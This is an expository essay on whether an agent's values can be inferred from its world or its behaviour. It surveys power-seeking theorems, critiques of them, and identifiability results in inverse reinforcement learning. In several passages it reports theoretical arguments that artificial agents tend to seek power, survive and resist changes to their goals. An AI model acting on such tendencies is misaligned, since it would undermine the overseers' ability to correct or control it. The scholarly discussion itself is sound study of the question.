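Suppose a creature can take one path to outcome A, or another to a clearing from which it can go on to B, C or D. It will stay at whichever outcome it reaches, and only that outcome matters to it. An observer has a perfect map but knows nothing about the creature's values, and so treats the values it places on the four outcomes as independent random draws from the same range. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the favourite. The second path is best unless the favourite is A, so it is best with probability 3/4.

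Turner and colleagues' argument does not require values to be drawn independently. Suppose the first path leads to A, which the creature values at 9, and the second leads to a choice of B, C or D, which it values at 5, 2 and 1. The first path is best, but if A and B swap values, the second is. The same swap turns any set of values that favours the first path into one that favours the second, so the second path is best in at least half of all rearrangements. Here the share is larger because A could also swap with C or D. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values, 6 give the 9 to A and 18 give it to B, C or D.

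The general theorem replaces outcomes with *visit distributions*, which record how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits counting for less. In the world of water and shade, a creature that starts in the shade, goes to the water and stays there makes one visit to the shade and $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ discounted visits to the water. The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the discounted visits to each state times its reward.

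Two actions, $a$ and $b$, may lead to separate parts of a world. The part beyond $a$ contains a copy of the part beyond $b$ if swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available after $b$ into one available after $a$. In that case, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards across states make $a$ better than $b$ as make $b$ better than $a$. This holds at every discount rate and follows entirely from the dynamics.

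For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, a looser match is enough. Turner and colleagues apply this version to the video game Pac-Man, at a moment when turning left would get the player killed. Death leads to a single final screen, while turning right keeps thousands of futures open. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore favour turning right, although hardly any of them resemble the real scoring system. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), proves that in a small example world, avoiding a dead end is best for at least three quarters of the rearrangements of every reward function. It also shows that the tendency grows stronger as the number of possible swaps increases.

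This does not mean that agents want options for their own sake. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a longer route keeps three outcomes open and a shortcut leads to only two of them. An agent that prefers earlier rewards should take the shortcut and give up the third outcome whenever its favourite is one of the other two, which happens two times out of three.

### What a predictable choice reveals

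The fork also shows how much an observer learns from watching. Picking out one of four equally likely favourites takes 2 bits of information, or two yes-or-no questions. If the creature takes the second path, three candidates remain, and the observer has gained

$$\log_2 4 - \log_2 3 \approx 0.42 \text{ bits}.$$

If it had taken the first path, the observer would have learned that its favourite was A and gained the full 2 bits. In general, a choice the observer expected with probability $p$ yields $-\log_2 p$ bits about the values behind it. The table shows what happens as the second path leads to more outcomes while the first still leads to one.

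| Outcomes on the second path | Probability that it is best | Bits needed to name the favourite | Bits gained when the creature takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.64 | 0.01 |

The better physics predicts a choice, the less an observer learns about values from seeing it. A walk to water in a dry country, for instance, reveals almost nothing. In the original example, once the creature is in the clearing, the map gives no reason to expect C rather than B or D, so the observer gains the remaining 1.58 bits when the creature goes to C.

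### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem makes strong assumptions. It covers worlds with finitely many states, whose agents see everything and always find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. Irregular chance events can also disrupt the match between two parts of a world, and no real valley contains an exact copy of another. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold in more realistic settings but have not proved it.

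Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, removes some of these restrictions. He considers any finite sequence of choices and chance events, and assigns values to the final outcomes. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. He shows that if one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated values is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, since a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

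Real choices usually close some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power can then predict what an agent with unknown values will do. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2 and leave the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others avoids it for certain in the first position, but only five times out of six in the second. An agent that cares about just one outcome gets it a third of the time in the first position and half the time in the second. To predict which position an agent will choose, an observer has to know something about the kind of values it has.

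Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is most predictable in agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, and much less predictable in agents with many rivals. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly selected desires, and finds that rational agents would still tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their present desires. These findings do predict something about agents' goals, but less than Bostrom's original list of five.

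### Possible goals and likely goals

A more serious difficulty is that a creature acts on the values it has, and other arrangements of those values may never have been realistic possibilities. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. He would rob her if these values were swapped, but that does not mean they could easily have been. If blackmail and murder were also options, far more rearrangements would favour a crime, but he would be hardly more likely to commit one.

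The best reply is that the 3/4 in the path example reflects the observer's ignorance. Someone who knows only the laws of a world may have no better option than to treat all outcomes alike. But the figure should change once the observer learns how the creatures acquired their values. If their ancestors fed at A for a million years, the first path may be the better prediction. Turner and colleagues also accept that some rearrangements may be more likely than others.

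Thorstad's other example is harder to answer. He replaces the dead end with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements favour going there. One could object that an agent would regard all those states as much the same, but if so, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

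The fork has the same problem. Suppose the creature can end up at A facing in any of a thousand directions, and the observer counts each direction as a separate outcome. The probability that the second path is best falls from 3/4 to 3/1003. The thousand states are physically distinct, but physics doesn't determine which differences matter to the creature. So even the prediction about means depends on an assumption about ends, in this case the modest one that creatures don't care which way they face.

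Thorstad also objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This counts against arguments that infer directly from a thing's usefulness that agents will pursue it. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the theorem, because a reward function can include everything an agent cares about and so can give bank robbery a low reward.

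### Biological needs

Dan Bruiger argues in *The Value Alignment Problem* (2021) that the orthogonality thesis is a human ideal mistaken for a fact about minds. In his view, the only true agents we know are organisms, which produce and maintain themselves and use their intelligence to serve their needs. He argues that such an agent has just one final goal, its own existence. Bostrom treats self-preservation as a means to other ends, but Bruiger thinks the other ends serve self-preservation. If he is right, an observer can know the final goal of every living thing without visiting its planet.

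Bruiger's claim that an organism's only final goal is to exist seems too strong even for life on Earth. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, which would be strange behavior if its only final goal were to exist. Bruiger could say that the real agent is the colony, but then the observer still has to find out what the individual bee wants. He also admits that people pursue goals that are sometimes contrary to their final goal as organisms. And a system can maintain itself without wanting to, as a body does when it regulates its temperature. Bruiger's argument is more convincing as a claim about which minds are likely. Creatures that have to feed and protect themselves probably occupy a small part of Bostrom's graph, as Bostrom's remarks about aliens suggest.

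### Moral truth

Moral realists believe in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Some expect intelligent creatures to discover these facts, as they would discover arithmetic, and to act on them. Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. If that is true, final goals should converge as intelligence grows.

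Bostrom replies that moral realism alone does not show that intelligent agents would have moral goals. Intelligence would also have to lead an agent to know the moral facts, and that knowledge would have to motivate it to act on them. Hume denied that beliefs can motivate on their own, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on this. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be brilliant at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand morality.

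He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at working out how to get what he wants.

A realist can answer that this defines intelligence too narrowly. A mind that can work out physics can presumably also examine its own goals, and being able to imagine a genius who counts sand does not make it likely that a real one would keep counting. Armstrong thinks convergence sounds plausible only because of the words people use for it. The phrase "rational beings" suggests agents who ought to agree about morality, but we would not expect a chess computer to start feeding the hungry once it played well enough. He adds that agents who foresaw such a change in their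 goals would try to prevent it. This last argument assumes that they care more about their present goals than about whether those goals are worth having, which a realist would dispute.

Even if the realists are right, the prediction rests on knowledge of morality, not physics. An observer who had worked out the moral truth could predict the ends of sufficiently rational creatures anywhere, without knowing their planet's climate or chemistry. The observer would still have to find out whether the creatures on a given planet reason that well, and whether moral reasons motivate them.

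## The view that behaviour in a known world reveals values

On this view, even an observer who cannot work out a creature's goals from its habitat, or from what would be useful to it, can calculate what it wants by knowing how its world works and watching how it behaves. *Inverse reinforcement learning* makes this a mathematical problem of finding the reward function from the dynamics and the policy.

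In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman raised an early version of the problem when he asked whether an engineer who saw the best way to control a system could work out what the controller was minimising. For instance, one might watch an autopilot and try to work out how heavily it penalises straying off course compared with moving the rudder. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, and the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in 2000.

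Ng and Russell considered rewards that depend only on the state. They proved that a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward in each state, $P_a$ contains the probabilities of each next state under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ contains the corresponding probabilities under the observed policy. The inverse matrix turns the rewards into discounted totals. The condition means that in every state, the agent's action leads to at least as good a future as any other action.

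If a creature in a world with two places, water and shade, goes to the water and stays there, Ng and Russell's condition requires only that the reward at the water be at least as high as the reward in the shade. A creature with a mild preference for water and one that finds the shade unbearable both satisfy it. So does a creature that values the two places equally, because any behaviour is then optimal. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, but the behaviour doesn't show that this reward is the true one.

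### What inconsistent choices reveal

A perfectly consistent agent shows which action it prefers but not how strongly. Many methods therefore assume an agent that usually takes the better action and sometimes doesn't:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now, and $\lambda$ sets how erratic the agent is. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that 90% of the time the creature makes the water-seeking choice, either staying at the water or going there from the shade. The odds are nine to one, so this choice must be worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ more than the alternative.

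In the most common version of this model, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which steers it away from plans that one slip would ruin. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller who takes a direct train rather than a slightly faster route with several changes. Econometricians derived the same formula from a model in which the agent always takes the option it likes best at that moment, but passing influences that the observer cannot see change how appealing each option is. Kang proves that, with suitable units, the two models produce identical behaviour. An observer therefore cannot tell from the data whether a creature that leaves the water one time in ten does so by mistake or for a passing reason.

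### One behaviour and many rewards

Even an erratic agent leaves a large gap in the observer's knowledge. Let $v(s)$ be the total that the agent expects from state $s$ onwards, including any bonus for variety. Cao and colleagues proved that the observer can choose $v$ freely. For any choice, exactly one reward function makes those totals correct and produces the observed policy:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s),$$

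where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The table applies the formula to the creature that seeks water 90% of the time, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. In all three columns $v$ is zero in the shade.

| State and action | $v = 0$ at the water | $v = 10$ at the water | $v = 2.44$ at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, stay | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Water, go | −2.30 | 7.70 | 0.14 |
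| Shade, go | −0.11 | −9.11 | −2.30 |
| Shade, stay | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

With $v = 0$, neither place is better to be in than the other, and the creature likes the acts of staying at the water and going to it for their own sake. With $v = 2.44$, it cares only about where it is, and it walks to the water only to be there.

For $v = 10$, leaving the water has a far higher reward than staying, but the creature would then have to get back, which reduces its total reward by 9.11. Leaving and returning at once gives a total of about −0.5, while staying for two steps gives about 1.7. The difference is 2.20, as in the other two columns, so the creature behaves in the same way.

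In one unchanging world, then, a complete record of behaviour does not reveal which of a creature's goals are final and which are instrumental. Cao and colleagues explain that each choice reflects both the immediate reward and the agent's preferences over future states, and an observer can recover only their sum from the policy. They add that many popular methods rest on the tacit assumption that $v$ is the same everywhere. Using those methods means treating every agent as short-sighted, like the creature of habit in the column for $v = 0$.

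Counting the unknowns gives the same result. The two-place world has four rewards, and the policy supplies one independent number for each of the two states, so two numbers remain undetermined. One adds the same amount to every reward, which is harmless, but the other is the difference between liking the acts and liking the water. In a world with a thousand states, a thousand numbers remain undetermined.

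### Potential shaping

The rewards in the table differ by what Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell called *potential shaping* in 1999. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on reaching $s'$ and gives up $\Phi(s')$ one step later. After discounting, the two amounts cancel, so no plan gains an advantage over another. In the example, the potential of the water is −10. Leaving the water adds 10 to the reward, raising it from −2.30 to 7.70, and moving to the water subtracts 9, lowering the reward from −0.11 to −9.11.

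Ng, Harada and Russell showed that potential shaping never changes which policies are best. Cao and colleagues proved that, in a fixed world, any other change to the rewards alters the behaviour of the erratic agents in their model. Kang notes that the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had reached this result in 2002, in econometric terms.

### Watching the same creature under different physics

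The ambiguity shrinks when the physics changes. If the ground turns to mud, so that going to the other place succeeds only half the time, the three reward functions in the table no longer predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ even more on the last step before the world ends, when the creature's actions have no further consequences.

| Share of water-seeking choices | $v = 0$ | $v = 10$ | $v = 2.44$ |
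|---|---|---|---|
| Original world | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Going succeeds half the time | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Last step, with nothing to follow | 90% | 0.1% | 50% |

The creature of habit carries on as before, because it likes the acts whether or not they succeed. The creature that gets 7.70 for leaving the water tries to leave more often, because it gets 7.70 even when it fails and stays in the water. In the shade, it tries less often to reach the water, because each attempt carries a penalty of 9.11 and only half of them succeed. An observer who sees the share fall to 80% can infer that being at the water is worth 10 more to the creature than being in the shade, which determines all four rewards up to a constant.

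Cao and colleagues prove this in general. If two worlds differ enough in how actions affect what happens next, the policies of two agents with the same rewards, one in each world, determine those rewards up to a constant. A difference in the agents' patience can also make this possible. In a simulation with ten states and five actions, they first inferred rewards from the policy of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95. These rewards reproduced the agent's behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy of a second agent with the same true rewards and a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered those rewards up to a constant and a small numerical error.

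Observing a single agent with a deadline can also be enough to identify its rewards. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less future to consider, until its choices reflect only immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues show that in many worlds, an observer who knows what the agent receives at the end can use this change in behaviour to determine the rewards up to a constant.

These methods need precise data. In the muddy world, the odds of a water-seeking choice satisfy

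$$\ln(\text{odds}) = 2.20 - 0.082\,\big(v(\text{water}) - v(\text{shade})\big).$$

The coefficient 0.082 is small, so a slight error in the odds causes a large error in $v$. If the true share is 90% and the observer counts 89%, the inferred difference between the places is 1.3 instead of zero. The methods also assume that wants stay fixed while the physics changes. This is plausible for one animal before and after a rainstorm, but much less so for two populations that have lived in different climates for generations.

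### Assumptions in place of a second world

Observers who cannot see a second world often assume something about the form of the reward instead. If they know that the creature cares only about its location, only the column for $v = 2.44$ is left, and the reward is fixed up to a constant.

Behaviour in a known world does not always reveal values. Suppose an animal spends every day ashore and every night at sea, whatever it does. Its choices show which beach and which patch of sea it prefers, but it never has to give up a day to gain a night. An observer could therefore attribute a higher reward to every day and a matching lower reward to every night, and still predict the same behaviour. For worlds without chance, Cao and colleagues prove that rewards attached to states are identifiable exactly when the states do not divide into groups that must be visited in a fixed rotation.

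Econometricians usually assume that they know the reward for one action in each state. In a well-known study of when a bus operator replaces its engines, that action is replacement, because the price of a new engine is on record. Kang shows that this is enough to recover all the other rewards. But an observer of an unfamiliar creature has no such record, and a bad guess can lead to wrong predictions. If the observer of the two-place world assumes that staying put is worth zero in both places, the formula implies that the creature gets 22 for each trip to the water and loses 22 for each trip away. Those rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly, but an observer who relied on them would predict that in the mud the creature will seek water 98% of the time.

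Kang also examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method that tries to learn from data how much of an action's appeal is reward and how much is potential. It resolves this ambiguity only if the reward depends on the state alone, the world contains no chance events, the states are suitably connected and visited, and training reaches its exact optimum.

### Worlds designed to reveal values

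In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh let the observer choose the world's dynamics instead of waiting for them to change, much as a psychologist chooses the layout of a maze for a mouse. They distinguish two reasons why an observer might fail to identify a reward function. In *representational* unidentifiability, two reward functions differ only in harmless ways, such as their units, and nothing can or need be done about it. In *experimental* unidentifiability, the reward functions represent different wants, but the experiments so far have not separated them. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of well-chosen worlds, which grows only logarithmically, can remove experimental unidentifiability.

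Binary search shows how so few experiments can be enough. Suppose a mouse likes cheese best, seed second and an empty corner least, and the observer assigns cheese a value of 1 and the corner a value of 0. In the first maze, one door always leads to seed, and the other leads to cheese or the corner with equal probability. If the mouse takes the gamble, seed is worth less than 0.5 to it, and the next maze can offer cheese with a probability of 0.25. Each maze halves the remaining range, so ten mazes locate the value of seed to within a thousandth.

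Complete indifference is an exception. A mouse that cares about nothing may do anything, including exactly what a cheese-lover would do, so no series of mazes can rule out indifference. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to be right only about agents that have preferences. They also assume the mouse always makes the best choice, and that its rewards depend only on where it ends up.

When the observer must pick from a fixed set of worlds, Amin and Singh propose choosing the most informative one at each step, and they show that this comes close to the best possible selection. Someone studying a distant planet cannot choose its physics, but seasons, floods and landslides change the outcomes of actions, and an observer could at least decide which of these changes to watch.

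### Rewards that depend on outcomes

So far the reward has depended on where the creature is and what it does, but creatures may also care about how an action turns out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) allow for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* and find a further ambiguity.

Suppose the path to the water floods one time in five, and a flood forces the creature to turn back. One creature values reaching the water at 1 and meeting the flood at 0, while another values them at 0 and 4. Setting out is worth 0.8 on average to each, so they behave the same way, although one wants the water and the other wants the flood. If the path starts to flood half the time, the averages become 0.5 and 2, and the creatures' behaviour diverges.

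A second flood rate can tell these two apart, but rewards that depend on outcomes also make potential shaping much harder to detect. In the muddy world, the creature with $v = 10$ could be identified because it got 7.70 for trying to leave the water, whether or not it succeeded. Suppose instead that it gets 7.70 when it gets away and −1.30 when it fails, and that its rewards for trying to reach the water depend on success in the same way. It will then seek water 90% of the time however muddy the ground is, exactly like the creature of habit. No change in the dynamics will distinguish the two, although a deadline or a change in patience still could. Cao and colleagues' result about two worlds therefore depends on knowing in advance that the rewards do not vary with the outcome.

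Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by grouping reward functions in two ways. One grouping puts together all the rewards that would produce the same data, and the other all the rewards that give the same answer to the observer's question. The data are good enough if every group of the first kind lies within a group of the second. To predict the creature's behaviour in its present world, an observer can use any reward that fits the data. To predict its behaviour in mud, the observer doesn't need to know whether it acts from habit or enjoys getting away from the water, but does need to know this to work out what the creature enjoys.

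The same paper shows that other kinds of evidence can reveal more about values than watching behaviour does. Suppose a creature could compare any two stretches of possible experience, including a single step against no experience at all, and made mistakes more often when the two were close in value. If the observer knew exactly how the chance of a mistake depended on the difference in value, enough comparisons would determine the reward of every possible step. A creature that never made mistakes would reveal less, because its answers would give only the order of the options and not how much they differed in value.

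### When the observer is slightly wrong

All these results assume that the observer has the right physics and the right model of how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate study what happens when these assumptions are wrong, and their results for physics are discouraging. They measure the distance between two reward functions, from 0 to 1, by how differently they rank the available policies. For the standard kinds of erratic agent, all the rewards that fit a policy are at distance 0 from one another in the world where the observer saw it. If the dynamics change even slightly, some of those rewards are at distance 1 from one another. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in any world where actions make a difference.

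The flooded path shows how a small change can do this. A creature that loses 1,000 by reaching the water and gains 4,004 by meeting the flood also averages 0.8 when the path floods 20% of the time. If the true rate is 21%, the average is about 51. Skalse and Abate find that mild errors about the dynamics or the discount factor can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

This is a worst case, and it relies on strange rewards. An observer who assumes that the creature cares only about where it is makes a much smaller error. Suppose the water is worth 2.44 more to the creature than the shade, and going succeeds half the time, so that the creature seeks water 88% of the time. An observer who wrongly believes that going always succeeds would infer a difference of 2.22. But the behaviour doesn't justify assuming that the creature cares only about where it is, so the observer needs some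 other reason to believe it, such as knowledge of how the creature evolved.

Some mistakes about how an agent chooses do more damage than others. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who assumes that the probability of each action rises exponentially with its value. Even if the agent follows some other rule, the observer will still identify the best policies correctly, as long as the agent tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about how erratic the agent is. If an observer instead assumes that the agent always chooses perfectly, any error in that assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about the agent's values.

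People depart from the standard models in known ways. They tend to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, and many are averse to risk. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found in 2021 that wrong models of behaviour can lead to large errors about rewards and that better models reduce these errors. Inferring rewards becomes much harder if the observer has no idea how rational the agent is.

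### Recovering what an agent knows about its world

A creature acts on its beliefs about the world. If it wrongly believes that the path to the water is flooded, it will stay where it is, and an observer who knows that the path is dry may conclude that it doesn't want water. To infer values from behaviour, the observer needs to know what the creature believes about the physical world as well as the physical facts.

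Richens and colleagues show how to extract such a picture from an agent that can pursue many different goals. Suppose the observer wants to know how often an attempt to go from the shade to the water succeeds. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals for its next hundred attempts, succeeding at most $k$ times or succeeding more than $k$ times, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If the path is clear 80% of the time, then as the observer varies $k$, the agent will switch goals when $k$ is close to 80, and the observer can infer the probability from that value.

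The agent does not have to be perfect. Let $n$ be the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle, and let $\delta$ be its failure rate, the largest share of the best possible chance of success that it gives up. The error in the recovered probability $P$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.8, goals of 101 steps and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.06. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the dynamics with a low average error.

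Richens and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results can do as well as possible at all its goals without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities in its world. Much as with the rewards, an observer learns about that world only from choices in which one step matters because of later ones.

Their theorem covers agents that see everything in their world and never choose at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops both conditions. An agent that randomises still has to favour the more likely goal when the two goals differ greatly in likelihood, so an observer can still find the point where it switches between them, though less precisely. For these agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds for agents competent at far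 fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

For an agent that succeeds at its goals, the recovered probabilities are close to the true ones. Richens and colleagues point out that the procedure also works for an agent with false beliefs, as long as its actions are nearly the best ones given those beliefs. The procedure then returns what the agent believes, so an observer could use it to discover that the creature in the shade thinks the path is flooded.

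But the observer must be able to set the agent's goals, which is possible with a robot that takes instructions and perhaps with a cooperative person. A wild creature pursues whatever goals it already has. When it stays in the shade, the observer can't work out what it wants without knowing what it believes, or the reverse.

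## The view that complete behaviour still leaves values open

A creature's mistakes can hide what it wants, just as its false beliefs can. Someone who resolves every morning to go to bed early, and stays up late every night, may prefer late nights or may just be bad at keeping resolutions. Methods that infer rewards from behaviour deal with such cases by making an assumption about how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption but let the observer know the dynamics of the world and the agent's complete policy. The observer can then predict everything the agent will do, and would learn nothing more by watching for longer. They prove that this knowledge is still compatible with the agent wanting anything at all.

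### Any wants fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is very short, and they call it trivial. For any policy and any reward function, one possible planner produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. This planner and the chosen reward function together fit the behaviour perfectly. The proof works because they allow a planner to be any rule that assigns a policy to each reward function. They also show the converse, that any planner capable of producing the observed policy does so for at least one reward function.

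The world of water and shade is small enough to count the explanations. If each of the four rewards is either 0 or 1, there are 16 possible reward functions. The creature has two actions in each of two places, so it can follow 4 policies. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, so there are $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, planners. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce the observed policy of going to the water and staying there. Wanting to be in the shade therefore fits the behaviour in as many ways as wanting to be at the water. An observer who thought all planners equally likely would learn nothing about the creature's wants by watching it.

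Changing the physics can distinguish between the reward functions of rational agents, but it doesn't help here. If the ground turns to mud, whatever the creature does in the mud becomes part of its policy, and there is another planner that produces this extended policy while ignoring all rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann present the theorem as an instance of Hume's principle that what ought to be does not follow from what is. The comparison is a little loose, because what a creature wants is a matter of psychology rather than of what ought to happen. But it fits one part of the problem, because calling an action a mistake means judging it by a standard that the behaviour does not supply.

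### The cost of guessing wrong

Someone who only wants to predict the creature can ignore all this. Someone who wants to help it can't, because a helper has to decide which outcomes are good for it. The helper's *regret* is the difference between the most reward the creature could have received and what it actually receives. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that if every reward function is possible, any policy $\pi$ that the helper follows satisfies

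$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Whatever the helper does, then, some possible reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret anyone could incur.

Suppose the helper carries the creature to the water or the shade each morning for ten days. The creature gets either 1 for each day at the water and 0 for each day in the shade, or the reverse. Ten days at the water give it either 10 or 0, and if it gets 0, the regret is 10. Five days in each place give it 5 in either case, so the regret is 5. The totals under the two reward functions always add up to 10, so no plan can guarantee a regret below 5. The general proof pairs every reward function with its mirror image in the same way.

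Everitt and colleagues studied machines that receive false readings of their own rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann treat imperfect behaviour as a similar false reading. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) thought that adapting the result had taken little work, and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their argument about simplicity more. The bound is also a worst case. It shows that a helper with no reason to rule out either reward function cannot guarantee anything better, not that helpers usually do this badly.

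### Explanations nobody would accept

Most people would say the creature wants water and knows how to get it. The table compares this explanation with four others that predict the same behaviour.

| Explanation | Water, stay | Water, go | Shade, go | Shade, stay | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Finds the plan with the highest total |
| Water-hating | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Finds the plan with the lowest total |
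| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Goes to the water and stays, whatever the rewards |
| Self-satisfied | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward |
| Self-thwarting | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward |

The indifferent creature follows a fixed habit and wants nothing. The self-satisfied creature wants to do whatever it does, and never looks further ahead than its next action. The self-thwarting creature wants to do anything except what it does, but it is so wrong about how to get what it wants that it always does the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three explanations *degenerate*. Anyone can construct them from the policy alone, without knowing anything about water or thirst.

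A helper would treat these creatures differently. It could take the thirsty creature to the water but would have to keep the water-hating one away. It should leave the self-satisfied creature alone and stop the self-thwarting one from doing whatever it is about to do. Nothing the helper did would matter to the indifferent creature.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring short descriptions, which usually rules out silly theories in science, does not rule out silly theories about what someone wants.

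A program that describes the pair of planner and reward function with the shortest description needs only a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. To get the self-satisfied creature, for instance, the program gives a reward of 1 to every action the policy chooses and 0 to every other, and adds a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The description of each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one. For similar reasons, reversing both the planner and the rewards, which turns the thirsty creature into the water-hating one, barely changes the length.

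Armstrong and Mindermann prove these steps only for a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which short programs can perform the conversions. They argue that ordinary programming languages qualify.

These steps do not yet show that simplicity favours the wrong answer. An observer who uses description length as a guide to probability typically halves an explanation's odds for each extra bit. If the thirsty explanation were the shortest and the self-satisfied one were 30 bits longer, the observer would favour thirst by about a billion to one. The argument therefore works only if the pair that people would accept is also considerably longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give three informal arguments in support.

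They argue first that human irrationality is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, an effect known as anchoring. An acceptable account of people's wants would have to specify how strong this bias is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. On the indifferent account, nobody ever makes a mistake, so describing biases takes no space.

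A second argument is that judgements about rationality depend on the judge. Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour in different ways. People also disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of what someone wants therefore reflects the person who wrote it as well as the person it describes. This supports the conjecture, but it also casts doubt on whether a single correct account exists.

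Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that thinkers have looked for thousands of years for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, without finding one. The NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft objected that it assumed this extra complexity, but found the explanation convincing after reading their response.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising explanations that take long to compute doesn't rule out the indifferent creature, because its habit takes no longer to compute than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. But an explanation could then treat the creature as indifferent in some situations and self-satisfied in others, in whatever proportion meets the requirement.

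### The comparison with physics

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the argument would prove too much, because degenerate explanations are just as easy to construct in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with initial conditions, much as one explains a policy by combining a planner with a reward function. One degenerate explanation is that the universe began as an empty void, with a law that makes every later event happen exactly as it did. Another is that the initial conditions already contained the whole of history and the laws do nothing.

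Armstrong and Mindermann's informal arguments seem to apply to physics too. Physics is complicated, and physicists have not found a complete theory after centuries. Laws and conditions also contain more information than a list of events, because they imply what would have happened if things had started differently. Yet most people who trust simplicity in physics would not stop trusting it for these reasons.

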